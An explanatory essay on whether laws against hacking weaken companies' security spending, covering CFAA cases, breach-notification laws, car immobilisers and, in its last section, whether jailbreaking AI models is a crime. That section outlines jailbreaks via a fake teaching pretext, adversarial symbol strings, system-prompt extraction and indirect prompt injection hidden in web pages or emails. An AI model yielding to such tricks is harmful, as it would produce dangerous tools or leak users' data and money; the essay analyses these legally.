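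A ten-week drop in attacks doesn't make it safe for a company to cut its defences. The people easiest to deter are probably also the ones that even modest security would have stopped, so deterring them removes little of the reason to invest. Deterrence could therefore crowd out some investment in security, but the effect looks small, at least where attackers can work from abroad. It might be larger for insiders, such as employees who misuse company databases, since their employer knows who they are and the police can find them. Van Buren narrowed the CFAA's coverage of such misuse, so an employer that had relied on the threat of prosecution would now have more reason to limit what each employee can open.

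### Does it stop people from reporting flaws?

A security researcher who finds a flaw usually wants to report it under a real name, and often has an employer who could be identified too. A criminal keeps quiet and uses a false name, so the same legal threat deters the researcher more. Suppose ten people are looking for a flaw in a product, six honest and four criminal, all equally likely to find it first. If a broad law scares off three of the honest people and one criminal, the chance that an honest person finds it first falls from 60% to 50%. The flaw may also stay hidden for longer because fewer people are looking, which would partly offset the harm.

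Security researchers report fearing legal action. In 2016 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, a survey of 414 security researchers. Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally made some kind of coordinated disclosure, which means giving the company a chance to fix the flaw before the public hears of it. Respondents chose to take part, and the survey would have missed people who had already given up research out of fear. It is fairly convincing evidence that legal risk changes how researchers deal with companies, but much weaker evidence about how many flaws go unfound.

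Companies have sometimes given security researchers reason to worry about legal action. In August 2008 three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on flaws in the tickets for Boston's subway. The transit authority sued them under the CFAA, and a judge ordered them not to speak. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, concluding that the CFAA probably didn't cover giving a talk. By then the conference was over, though the organisers had already handed out the slides. Volkswagen had more success in an English court in 2013, using a different area of law.

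Publicity pushes companies to fix security flaws. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) compared how quickly companies fixed flaws before and after the public learned of them. Disclosure raised the chance that a company would release a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. If fear of the CFAA keeps a researcher quiet about a flaw, the company faces less pressure to fix it and customers get no warning. This is the clearest evidence that a hacking law could reduce a company's effort on security, although the study didn't look at hacking law, and publicity also helps attackers until the fix arrives.

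A company can remove the legal risk to outside researchers by inviting them to look for flaws. In 2016 the US Defense Department ran a programme called Hack the Pentagon, in which about 1,400 people registered to search some of its public websites and found 138 valid flaws. It cost around $150,000. Many technology companies now run similar programmes and pay for useful reports. Legality under the CFAA depends on permission, so the law does the least harm to research at companies that already take security seriously. Companies that neglect security are best able to use the law to keep researchers away, and their customers most need outside checks.

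### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, who try to avoid harming anyone, and who use what they learn mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. It doesn't cover someone who finds a flaw and then demands money to keep quiet.

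Criminals and researchers often do the same thing to a computer, and the policy helps by distinguishing them by purpose and conduct. But it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and a later administration can change it without asking Congress. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, still counted the policy among researchers' protections in March 2025, along with Van Buren and the exemption for security research that the Library of Congress has added to Section 1201.

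Xiao and colleagues ran into a different problem while planning a study of whether people could fool online age checks with simple disguises and other people's identity cards. They designed the study to avoid unauthorised access, so that it wouldn't violate the CFAA. But participants would still have to present false information, which might break laws against fraud and misuse of identity documents. The policy on hacking charges doesn't cover those laws.

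This could affect much research. Testers pretend to be employees to see whether staff will give out a password, and researchers set up false accounts to see how a website treats different users. Xiao and colleagues also include attacks on AI systems. Some researchers argue that a narrower CFAA would improve the security of machine learning, but it would therefore remove only part of the legal risk. Nobody seems to have measured whether reports of flaws rose after the 2022 policy, and any rise would be difficult to attribute to it because reward programmes and the number of researchers were growing anyway.

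### Laws that push companies to do better

The CFAA places no obligations on companies that make insecure products. In 2001, Congress amended it to bar lawsuits under the Act over the negligent design of hardware or software. Victims and regulators have to use other laws, several of which now exist.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought dozens of cases over poor security. The most important was against Wyndham, a hotel group. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to the FTC. The agency accused Wyndham of storing card numbers as readable text, allowing easily guessed passwords and failing to use firewalls between its hotels and its corporate network.

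The hotel group Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when it is itself the victim of a crime. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2015 and let the case go ahead, because the hackers' crimes didn't excuse the company if its own carelessness had made the harm likely. Wyndham settled that December and agreed to maintain a security programme for customers' card data, with regular audits, for 20 years.

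This ruling makes it somewhat harder for companies to escape responsibility by blaming the hacker. The test for unfairness also suits the problem well, since a breach alone isn't enough to break the law. The FTC has to show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition don't outweigh. But Wyndham paid no fine, and the FTC usually can't impose one for a first offence of this type. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" security programme without saying what the company had to do. Companies do face a real threat of enforcement, but one that expects a warning before it has to pay anything might wait for that warning before improving its security.

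In the earlier model's terms, breach notification laws raise a company's loss from each successful attack by making it more embarrassing and expensive. In July 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had taken their unencrypted personal data, and by 2018 every state had such a law. A company that could once have kept a break-in secret now has to write to its customers, answer their questions and perhaps pay for credit monitoring.

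Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states before and after they passed laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This doesn't show how much of the reduction came from better security, because customers who are notified of a breach can also cancel their cards.

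Even when companies buy more protection, they may not lose less data. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (2011), Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that publicised data losses did not fall at hospitals that adopted encryption, and that losses from staff fraud and missing equipment rose. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who has the password, and people may have become less careful with laptops they believed were safe. A regulator that measured robustness by spending on encryption would have missed these losses.

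The European Union has gone further by regulating the products themselves. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From December 2027, they also may not sell products with known exploitable flaws and must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

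A separate EU directive on product liability applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim compensation when a defect injures them, damages their property or destroys their personal data. Under the directive, someone else's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the preamble gives the example of a hacker exploiting a security flaw. This answers Wyndham's argument more thoroughly than the American ruling did, since the victim can collect from the manufacturer even when the hacker is guilty and can't be found. But a business that loses a week's sales to an attack has no claim under the directive.

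It's too early to know how the European rules will affect security. They could fail the way the FCC's rule on serial numbers apparently did, if manufacturers declare that their products comply and nobody checks. But they do put costs on the companies that can fix the flaws. The losses from cloning also fell on such companies, the carriers, without any action by Congress.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have tested whether companies' security spending varies with the strength of the hacking laws that protect them. Research on cybercrime law counts attacks, and research on breach laws counts identity theft or data losses. Claims that the CFAA has or hasn't made companies neglect security therefore rest on theory and on cases like these.

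Researchers could test whether anti-hacking laws lead companies to spend less on security. Hui, Kim and Wang used the dates on which countries began enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime to estimate its effect on attacks, and the same dates would work for security budgets if enough companies in those countries shared theirs. A split among American courts offers another rough test. For about a decade before Van Buren, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees who misused data they were allowed to see had broken the CFAA, so employers in some states had stronger legal protection than employers in others. If legal protection makes companies neglect security, companies in the states with the broader law should have been slower to restrict what their employees could open.

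## What made car makers fit strong immobilisers?

Phone carriers fought cloning because they paid for the stolen calls. When a car is stolen, the owner and the insurer bear the loss, and the owner may even buy the replacement from the same maker. Theft was also a crime long before cars had electronics. The earlier model predicts that a maker that bears such a small share of the loss will spend very little on protection, however heavy the penalty for thieves.

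That fits the age of mechanical locks fairly well. Cook and MacDonald (2011), in *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime*, report that Germany required steering-column locks on every car in 1961, and that American makers began fitting them in 1969 because of a federal mandate. But by about 2009 most new American cars had an immobiliser, a much better device, even though no American law required one.

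### How an immobiliser works

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting without the right key. Potter and Thomas explain in *Engine Immobilisers* that it cuts off the ignition, the fuel, the starter or some combination of them. If a car has no immobiliser, a thief can "hot-wire" it by bypassing the ignition lock.

The method is much like the authentication that phone carriers used against cloning. A chip in the plastic head of the key shares a secret number with the car. When the driver turns the key, the car sends the chip a random challenge, and the engine starts only if the chip sends back the correct answer, which it computes from the challenge and the secret number using a cipher.

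Some early immobilisers were simpler. In January 1996, Down To Earth's *Not so easy* reported that security experts feared thieves could use a hidden receiver to intercept the code on its way to the engine. Siemens was adding the challenge to prevent this. How well the challenge works depends on the cipher and on how many secret numbers are possible, and a car buyer can't see either.

### Compulsory in Europe, optional in America

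The European Union adopted its immobiliser rule in November 1995 and applied it to all new passenger cars from October 1998. Australia followed in 2001 and Canada in 2007. The figures below come from Cook and MacDonald and from *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013).

| | Rule for new cars | Share of new cars with an immobiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Compulsory from October 1998 | About 20% in 1994, 100% in 1998 |
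| Canada | Compulsory from 2007 | Practically all from then on |
| United States | No requirement | Under 5% in 1989, 86% some 20 years later |

Immobilisers appeared around 1990 in both Europe and the United States, and car makers at first fitted them mainly to expensive models. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one then rose from a fifth to all of them in four years, while in the United States it took two decades for most new cars to have one.

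It's less clear that the mandate started the change. Of the 24 models that van Ours and Vollaard studied, 13 seem to have had an immobiliser as standard by 1995, and the EU didn't adopt the rule until November of that year. Some makers were anticipating the rule, but insurers also had an interest in immobilisers. Car theft in Europe had soared in the early 1990s, partly because the fall of the Iron Curtain in 1989 opened new markets for stolen cars. The German insurer Allianz published a list of approved immobilisers, and van Ours and Vollaard used its records to date each model's change. The mandate probably mattered most for the makers that would otherwise have been the last to fit immobilisers.

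The United States had a mild rule of its own. A 1984 law led to a requirement that makers of frequently stolen models stamp identification numbers on the main parts, and makers could apply for an exemption if they fitted a good enough anti-theft device as standard. But marking the parts cost only $4.92 a car, so the saving from an exemption can't have covered the cost of many immobilisers.

### What the Dutch mandate did to theft

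Van Ours and Vollaard used records of car thefts in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008. They compared cars of the same model built before and after the immobiliser became standard, adjusting for the car's age and the calendar year. Tougher policing in a given year would have affected both groups alike, so it can't easily explain a gap between them.

Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72% compared with cars that lacked one. But thieves partly switched to older cars, whose risk rose by 26%. After allowing for this shift, they estimated a net reduction of 46%.

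These percentages are somewhat too high because the paper reports coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the theft rate as if they were percentage changes, which exaggerates large falls. The exact conversion gives 51% instead of 72%, and 37% instead of 46%. The displacement estimate is also imprecise. Still, a fall of more than a third is very large for a device that cost no more than €50 a car.

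Van Ours and Vollaard calculated the cost of preventing one theft by assuming that a car lasts 14.5 years and that thieves would otherwise steal one car in 200 each year. With their 46% figure, an immobiliser prevents about 0.033 thefts over the car's life, so each prevented theft costs about €1,500, or about €1,900 with the corrected figure. Estimates of what a vehicle theft costs society range from €5,000 to €12,000, so the mandate saved society much more than it cost with either figure.

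The effect was about twice as large for small, cheap cars as for bigger ones. For executive cars, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Joyriders who would take any car they could start gave up, while professionals who wanted a particular BMW found other ways to get it, such as stealing the key or lifting the car onto a truck. Evidence from other countries also suggests that immobilisers reduce theft. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that evaluates crime programmes, rates immobilisers in Australia as effective. In Britain, thefts of cars fell sharply after 1999 while thefts of motorbikes held steady, according to a research summary by Russell Webster. Thieves can carry a motorbike away without starting it, so an immobiliser does less to protect it.

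Few people bought an immobiliser before the mandate, even though spending €50 on one saved society roughly €180 to €220 in expected theft costs. At most 10% of older Dutch cars on sale in 2012 had one that the owner had added or chosen as an extra. Van Ours and Vollaard think this is because people are bad at preparing for rare events. Insurance probably contributed too, because insured owners get most of their money back. Car makers therefore had little demand to respond to.

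### Cheap ciphers in compulsory devices

A mandate can get immobilisers into every car without ensuring that they are very good. The European specification called for at least 50,000 possible codes, and makers far exceeded that, but many relied on ciphers that chip companies had designed privately and kept secret. Four such systems dominated the market. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015) reports that academics broke all four.

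Megamos Crypto was the last of these ciphers to be broken. Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo, among others, used it in many of their cars. Its 96-bit secret key was long enough, but Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) found in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* that the cipher's internal state was only 56 bits. Some car makers had weakened it further by filling a third of the key with zeros. In one car, the pattern suggested that only about 17 million keys were possible. Many key chips also had their memory unlocked, or locked with a publicly known default code.

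The researchers developed three attacks, all of which required brief radio contact with both the car and its key. One depended mainly on the cipher, while the other two exploited careless settings that the makers could have corrected at almost no cost. A chip with a well-tested public cipher would have cost at most a dollar more, and Verdult and colleagues were surprised that companies selling $50,000 cars wouldn't pay it.

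In the car makers' defence, thieves found the new immobilisers nearly impossible to defeat for about the first ten years, and van Ours and Vollaard saw no decline in the protection they gave over that time. A better cipher would have done little to stop thieves who stole keys from people's houses. Professional thieves later learned to take over a car's electronics with diagnostic equipment. The researchers began studying immobilisers because Dutch police told them that cars were disappearing and nobody could explain how.

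### The Volkswagen injunction

The researchers informed EM Microelectronic, the Swiss company that made the chip, in November 2012. Volkswagen learned of the planned paper only in May 2013, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). The supply chain may explain part of the delay, because none of the suppliers would have to deal with customers whose cars were stolen. The French company Thales had designed the cipher, EM put it on a chip, Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen bought the immobiliser.

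Flavio Garcia, one of the researchers, had moved to the University of Birmingham, so Volkswagen could sue in England. On 25 June 2013 the High Court temporarily barred the researchers from publishing the cipher. The case rested on breach of confidence, the misuse of secret information, rather than on laws about car theft or circumvention. English law generally lets buyers take a product apart to learn how it works. But the researchers had got the cipher from a Bulgarian company's locksmith software, and the judge doubted that the company had obtained it legitimately, according to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*.

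The judge acknowledged the value of academic freedom but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". He wrote that he would have refused an order meant only to spare Volkswagen embarrassment. In a passage that a reader quotes under Princeton CITP's *British Court Blocks Publication of Car Security Paper*, he wrote that the researchers could still announce that an attack existed and that the companies "now know what the problem is". He seems to have assumed that companies fix the problems they know about.

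The paper came out in August 2015, after the researchers agreed to remove one detail that would have helped thieves, according to Insurance Journal's *VW's Keyless Entry Systems Vulnerable to Hacking* (2016). By then, they understood that somebody had addressed the two attacks that exploited careless settings. Those fixes were cheap, but fixing the weakness in the cipher itself would have required a complete redesign. The December 2015 article by Verdult and Garcia lists a 2014 Seat Ibiza among the Megamos cars they had tested. Seat belongs to Volkswagen, so the group was apparently still using the chip in some new cars a year or more after the warning to EM.

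Volkswagen did improve its newer designs. In 2016 it said that cars on its current platform, including the Golf, were more secure than older ones (Wheels24, 2016). But it was responding to a different paper, in which Garcia, Oswald and colleagues showed that the remote door locks on most of the group's cars since 1995 relied on a few master keys. The first Golf on that platform went on sale in 2012, before the lawsuit, so the injunction can't have caused or delayed its design. The University of Birmingham says its researchers brought about product redesigns, but gives no details.

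Secrecy didn't lead to a visible rise in theft. Connett (2015), in *Car-hacking scandal*, reported that thefts of Volkswagen models fell by about 40%, from nearly 3,800 in 2010 to 2,260 in 2014, and suggested that the company's determination was getting results. But the fall began three years before the injunction, and without figures for other makes we can't tell much about whether secrecy helped.

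In a 2008 Dutch case, by contrast, the court refused to stop researchers at Radboud University from publishing flaws in a smart card that London and the Netherlands used for public transport. The chip's maker, NXP, had tried to block publication. By the end of 2009 London was issuing cards with a stronger chip, and publication may well have sped up the change. But a transport authority loses its own fares when people forge cards, and plastic cards are much easier to replace than the electronics in a car. Makers also sometimes act without publicity. NXP told Insurance Journal that car makers had been gradually replacing its older Hitag2 immobiliser chip since 2006, a year before the chip's cipher appeared online.

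### Hyundai and Kia in the United States

Hyundai and its sister company Kia kept selling American drivers cars with a plain metal key and no immobiliser long after their competitors had stopped. In the 2015 model year, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 96% of other makers' models, according to the insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Canadian law required both companies to fit immobilisers.

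Around 2020, young people in Milwaukee found a quick way to start the unprotected cars, and videos of it later spread on TikTok. Hyundais and Kias made up about two-thirds of the cars stolen in Milwaukee in 2021. Among models from 2015 to 2019, insurance claims for theft that year were nearly twice as common for the two brands as for all other makes. HLDI found that theft claims rose from 1.6 per 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 in the first half of 2023. By February 2023, federal regulators had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

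This is probably the clearest comparison between punishing attackers and putting a duty on the maker. Stealing a car was a crime in both countries, and the same companies sold cars in both and fitted immobilisers where the law required them. But this is weak evidence that theft law led them to spend less on security in the United States, because their competitors faced the same theft laws and nearly all of them fitted immobilisers anyway. A simpler explanation is that leaving the device out saved money and, until 2020, hardly anyone noticed.

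Hyundai made immobilisers standard on cars built from November 2021, but this didn't help the millions already on the road. In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update that blocks the method of starting the engine shown in the videos. HLDI found that updated cars had 64% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle than similar cars without the update. But many owners never installed the update, and some older cars couldn't take it.

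Eighteen state attorneys general asked the federal road safety agency to order a recall of Hyundai and Kia cars. It declined in June 2023, saying that federal standards don't require an immobiliser and that the danger came from criminal conduct. The two companies made a similar argument, blaming social media and lax policing, when cities including Seattle, Cleveland and Milwaukee sued them over the cost of the thefts. A federal judge let the main claims proceed that November, reasoning that the thefts were foreseeable. The regulator's answer shows how a law against attackers can weaken the case for imposing a duty on makers, even if no maker considered that law when setting its budget.

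The companies settled with car owners for up to $145 million in compensation, and a court gave final approval in October 2024. In December 2025 they settled with 35 attorneys general, agreeing to put immobilisers in every future car they sell in the United States and to offer owners a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition, with repairs running from early 2026 to early 2027. Minnesota's attorney general said the repairs could cost more than $500 million. At the Dutch estimate of €50 a car, fitting immobilisers to the roughly nine million cars involved would have cost about €450 million. The companies may therefore have saved nothing by leaving immobilisers out, but they did not have to pay until more than a decade after the first of those cars left the factory.

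### Insurers and theft ratings

Insurers pay for stolen cars, so they should be good at putting pressure on makers, and they have done so when losses became very large. In early 2023 State Farm and Progressive stopped selling new policies for some Hyundais and Kias in certain American cities. In Britain, some insurers refused to cover Range Rovers in London or quoted very high premiums. Their maker, Jaguar Land Rover, announced in November 2023 that it was spending more than £10 million to improve the security of cars it had already sold. It had also begun offering its own insurance, which gave it a direct stake in reducing thefts.

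Insurance sometimes puts only weak pressure on car makers. According to Cook and MacDonald, only nine American states required insurers to give discounts for anti-theft devices, typically 15% to 20% off the part of the policy that covers theft. The discount goes to the driver, so the maker benefits only if it leads drivers to choose that maker's cars. An insurer that persuades a customer to protect a car also shares the benefit with its competitors, because a general drop in theft reduces their claims.

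Published theft ratings could help by showing buyers which models thieves prefer. The British government began publishing an index of the most stolen cars in 1992, partly to shame makers into improving security, and security did improve over the following years. But insurers were demanding better locks at the same time and the European mandate soon followed, so the index's own effect is unknown. Ratings also cover only past thefts. A buyer who checked the theft record of a 2015 Kia in 2016 would have seen little to worry about, because thieves hadn't yet learned how easy it was to steal.

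Of the four pressures on car makers, the mandate has the best evidence. Insurers and lawsuits also led companies to act, but usually after a wave of theft had begun, and the Jaguar Land Rover case involved expensive cars whose owners could afford to switch to another make. A mandate works before the thefts happen, but the standard stays the same until the regulator updates it, while thieves improve their methods.

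### LoJack and the police

Unlike an immobiliser, LoJack relies on the police. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch on a small radio transmitter hidden in the car and follow its signal with receivers in their patrol cars. The company claims that 90% of stolen cars with LoJack are recovered, compared with 63% of those without it.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt (1998) studied how car theft changed as LoJack, a hidden transmitter, spread to more American cities. Cook and MacDonald report that Ayres and Levitt found each dollar spent on LoJack reduced the cost of car theft by about $10. Thieves can't tell which cars have a transmitter, because LoJack bans any visible sign of it. If only 2% of cars have one, a professional who steals 100 cars a year has an 87% chance of stealing at least one car with a transmitter. The signal can lead police to the garage where the thief's customers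 are breaking up cars for parts.

LoJack and policing make each other more effective, but owners still buy too little of the technology. An owner paid $695 for it, while strangers gained more than $1,300 a year from the thefts it deterred. In some Mexican states, Ford fitted LoJack to certain models at its own expense. Thefts of those models fell by more than half there but rose in states outside the programme.

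### Banning the thieves' equipment

Many recent thefts involve cars that unlock and start when the key is nearby. Thieves use radio equipment to relay the signal from a key inside the house, and the car starts as if the key were next to it. A stronger cipher doesn't help, because the genuine key still gives the correct response. Makers can instead design keys that switch off when they lie still, or cars that measure how far away the key is. Verdult and colleagues note that researchers demonstrated the problem in 2011 on the keyless systems then in use, so makers have had a long time to adopt these designs.

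In February 2025 the British government introduced a bill to ban making, importing, supplying or possessing electronic devices for stealing vehicles, with sentences of up to five years in prison. It estimated that such devices were involved in 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales. Carrying equipment for theft was already illegal, but prosecutors had to prove that the person intended to use it. Under the bill, someone caught with a device in suspicious circumstances would instead have to show a legitimate reason for having it. The car makers' trade body welcomed the plan, arguing that its members were already investing heavily and that technology alone couldn't stop organised gangs.

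In February 2024, Canada's industry minister announced plans to ban devices that copy the signals of wireless keys, including the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized gadget popular with hobbyists and security testers. Its maker replied that it can't be used to steal modern cars, because their key codes change with each use. Security researchers objected that a ban would take away their tools and leave the cars just as insecure, and said the government should make car companies fix the cars. The minister later said he wanted to restrict only illegitimate users. In June, Parliament made it a crime to possess or distribute an electronic device for the purpose of car theft, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

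Canadian insurers wanted the government to update the immobiliser standard, which dated from 2007 and didn't deal with relayed signals. The Canadian Vehicle Manufacturers' Association, which represents Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, preferred more prosecutions and more inspections at the ports, where gangs ship stolen cars abroad. Each group wanted somebody else to bear the cost. The government also promised to modernise the standard, but technical standards usually take years, while the new offence received royal assent less than five months after the minister announced it.

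There is a reasonable argument for combining a new security standard with a ban on theft devices. A new standard covers only new cars, and van Ours and Vollaard estimate that replacing nearly every car on the road takes about 25 years. Until then, a ban could give some protection to owners of insecure cars. It also has a better chance of working than a ban on software, because relay equipment is a physical object that customs officers can seize and that the thief has to bring to the victim's street. The bans are too new to show whether car makers will respond by spending less on security. If they do, the cuts should appear first in cars that no insurer refuses to cover.

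## Is it already illegal to get around an AI model's safeguards?

It isn't clear that getting around an AI model's safeguards is a crime, whereas defeating an immobiliser to steal a car plainly is. This matters for crowding out because a law can only reduce spending on safeguards that it protects.

Suppose a subscriber asks a chatbot to write a tool for cracking passwords, and the model refuses. The subscriber then claims to be teaching a cybersecurity class and asks for an example of a forbidden password-cracking tool, and the model writes one. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) uses a similar example. The subscriber has paid, logged in to their own account and typed only English. Using the tool to break into somebody's computer could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but it's much less clear that getting the model to write the tool does.

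### Is a refusal a gate?

The subscriber had permission to use the model, so the CFAA applies only if they went beyond that permission. Since Van Buren, that has depended on whether they entered a part of the system that was off limits to them.

In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, the legal scholar Kilovaty (2024) argued that getting around an AI model's safeguards can already be illegal. He wrote that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, and that a user who deliberately bypasses this code has gone through a closed gate. He compared this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a box meant for ordinary text and the database runs them. Orin Kerr, a leading scholar of computer crime, regards SQL injection as illegal. In both cases the attacker types into a box they are allowed to use and gets something the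 system would normally withhold.

The CFAA also requires that the person obtain information and act intentionally. Kilovaty (2025) argues in *Hacking Generative AI* that an answer counts as information even if the model composes it on the spot. As for intent, some prompts are hard to explain innocently. In one of his examples, a model declined to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate it. He proposes limiting prosecution to a small set of harmful and dangerous cases.

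His argument applies better to a usage filter than to refusal training. Refusal training only adjusts the same parameters that produce the model's other answers, so no separate piece of code keeps the subscriber from the password cracker.

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, reached a more cautious conclusion. Someone with no permission to use a model who breaks in and extracts information from it is almost certainly liable. For a subscriber, they found a plausible case for liability but called it "not definitive". They think the answer depends on what counts as a separate "area" of an AI model, and the language of *Van Buren* supports both sides.

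Some passages in Van Buren describe a person entering an area where they aren't allowed. On that reading, the subscriber probably didn't break the law, because they only typed in a text box they were entitled to use. Albert and colleagues compare them to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages describe a person obtaining information located in an area that is off limits, which doesn't seem to require entering it. On that reading, the subscriber might have broken the law by getting the information from outside.

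Even the second reading has trouble with the password cracker, because the tool didn't exist anywhere until the model wrote it. Kilovaty's point about composed answers shows that the subscriber obtained information, but not that it came from a forbidden area. The case for liability is stronger when a jailbreak extracts something that already existed, such as private training data or the system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives the model before the user's request). Albert and colleagues mostly use these examples when they discuss areas.

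*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* takes the opposite view from Kilovaty, calling it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking. The user bypasses no password or actual code restriction, and only asks a question that the model will answer against its creator's wishes. This seems the better reading of the statute when the safeguard is refusal training, but no court seems to have decided the question. In February 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts, but it was asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's copyright suit and wasn't suing anyone for hacking.

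If Kilovaty is right, courts would still have to decide whether the refusal must be hard to get around. Kerr thinks that bypassing code should be a crime only if the code is a "real barrier" and more than a "speed bump". Under that test, the CFAA might not protect a developer whose model can be bypassed with a simple cover story, which would give the developer a reason to train the model to refuse more reliably. Kilovaty doubts that courts could apply the test to AI, and suggests paying more attention to the user's intent and to what the model produced. Using a poorly safeguarded model to make malware would then be as criminal as using a robust one, so the developer would gain no legal advantage by improving the safeguards.

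Suing the subscriber would be difficult in any case. A civil claim under the CFAA generally requires the company to show a loss of at least $5,000, and Albert and colleagues note that Van Buren seems to limit this to technological harm. One persuasive paragraph about a cybersecurity class doesn't cost the developer nearly that much. Prosecutors can bring a misdemeanour charge without showing such a loss, but a felony charge can depend on the information being worth more than $5,000, and Kilovaty admits that nobody knows how to price dangerous instructions.

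The CFAA separately punishes people who intentionally damage a computer by sending it code or commands. Courts have generally held that merely revealing information isn't damage, so an ordinary jailbreak wouldn't count. A prompt that corrupts a model's memory or disrupts the service for other users might count. Albert and colleagues think free-speech law could then protect a defendant who typed only plain English, although a court might decide that a prompt works more like computer code than like speech.

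The CFAA fits even less well when the attacker never uses the AI system. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and another person's AI assistant reads and follows them, perhaps leaking the user's password or sending money. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, points out that the attacker passes through no gate, while the assistant was allowed to read the page. Khanna would amend the CFAA to cover these attacks and also make companies that deploy such assistants liable if they neglect reasonable protections. SQL injection, the basis of Kilovaty's analogy, offers a precedent for that liability. In 2003, the FTC reached a settlement with the clothing company Guess over its failure to protect customers against SQL injection.

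### Filters, bans and stolen keys

In the typical arrangement Albert and colleagues describe, the user's request must pass a filter before it reaches the model, so the filter looks something like a gate.

But a user who rewords a request hasn't obviously gone around the filter. The filter examined the request and let it through, even if the wording was deceptive. Changing the request's technical settings so that the filter never runs looks more like ordinary hacking, and a court could find a closed gate there without deciding how to classify a refusal.

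An account ban denies access more clearly than a filter does, since the developer has told a particular person to stay out. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop. Someone who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position, at least if the ban clearly withdrew permission to use the service rather than just closing one account.

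A stolen API key is the easiest case. Developers usually connect to an AI model with an API key, a long string of random characters that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who uses someone else's key without permission has no authority for that access, whatever they ask the model to do.

### What the Copyright Office said

The software behind an AI model may be a copyrighted work, so Section 1201 might protect the controls on access to it. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover research into bias in generative AI, and security companies and academics asked for it to cover other harmful outputs. They said researchers often had to use jailbreaks, get around limits on the number of requests, or open new accounts after a ban.

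In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusing the exemption, mainly because the researchers didn't seem to need it. The *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) concluded that none of this conduct was likely to violate Section 1201. The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

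The reasoning depends on what counts as an "effective" control. A password counts because the user has to supply it to get in. In the Register's view, refusal training, hidden instructions and usage filters don't count, because a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get through them without the user supplying anything like a password. The Register also doubted that a jailbreak circumvents anything, since the system seems to process it like any other prompt. The strings of odd symbols in Kilovaty's example came closest to traditional circumvention, but they didn't persuade the Register either.

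Limits on the number of requests also fell outside the definition, because they require users to refrain from sending requests rather than supply something. OpenAI's documentation explains how to space out requests to stay within the limit. In the Register's view, opening a new account or borrowing a colleague's isn't circumvention, because the person supplies what the login system requires.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, agreed about almost everything. But it thought it would be circumvention for a researcher to use a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the model was trained to keep secret. As with the CFAA, the most convincing example of a violation involves text that already existed.

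Making an AI filter stronger probably wouldn't bring it within Section 1201, because even a filter that missed only 1% of forbidden content wouldn't require a key from the user. One of the tests that the Register cited found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them. The Register used that result to show how blurred the line is between allowed and forbidden requests, not to argue that the statute excludes filters for being weak.

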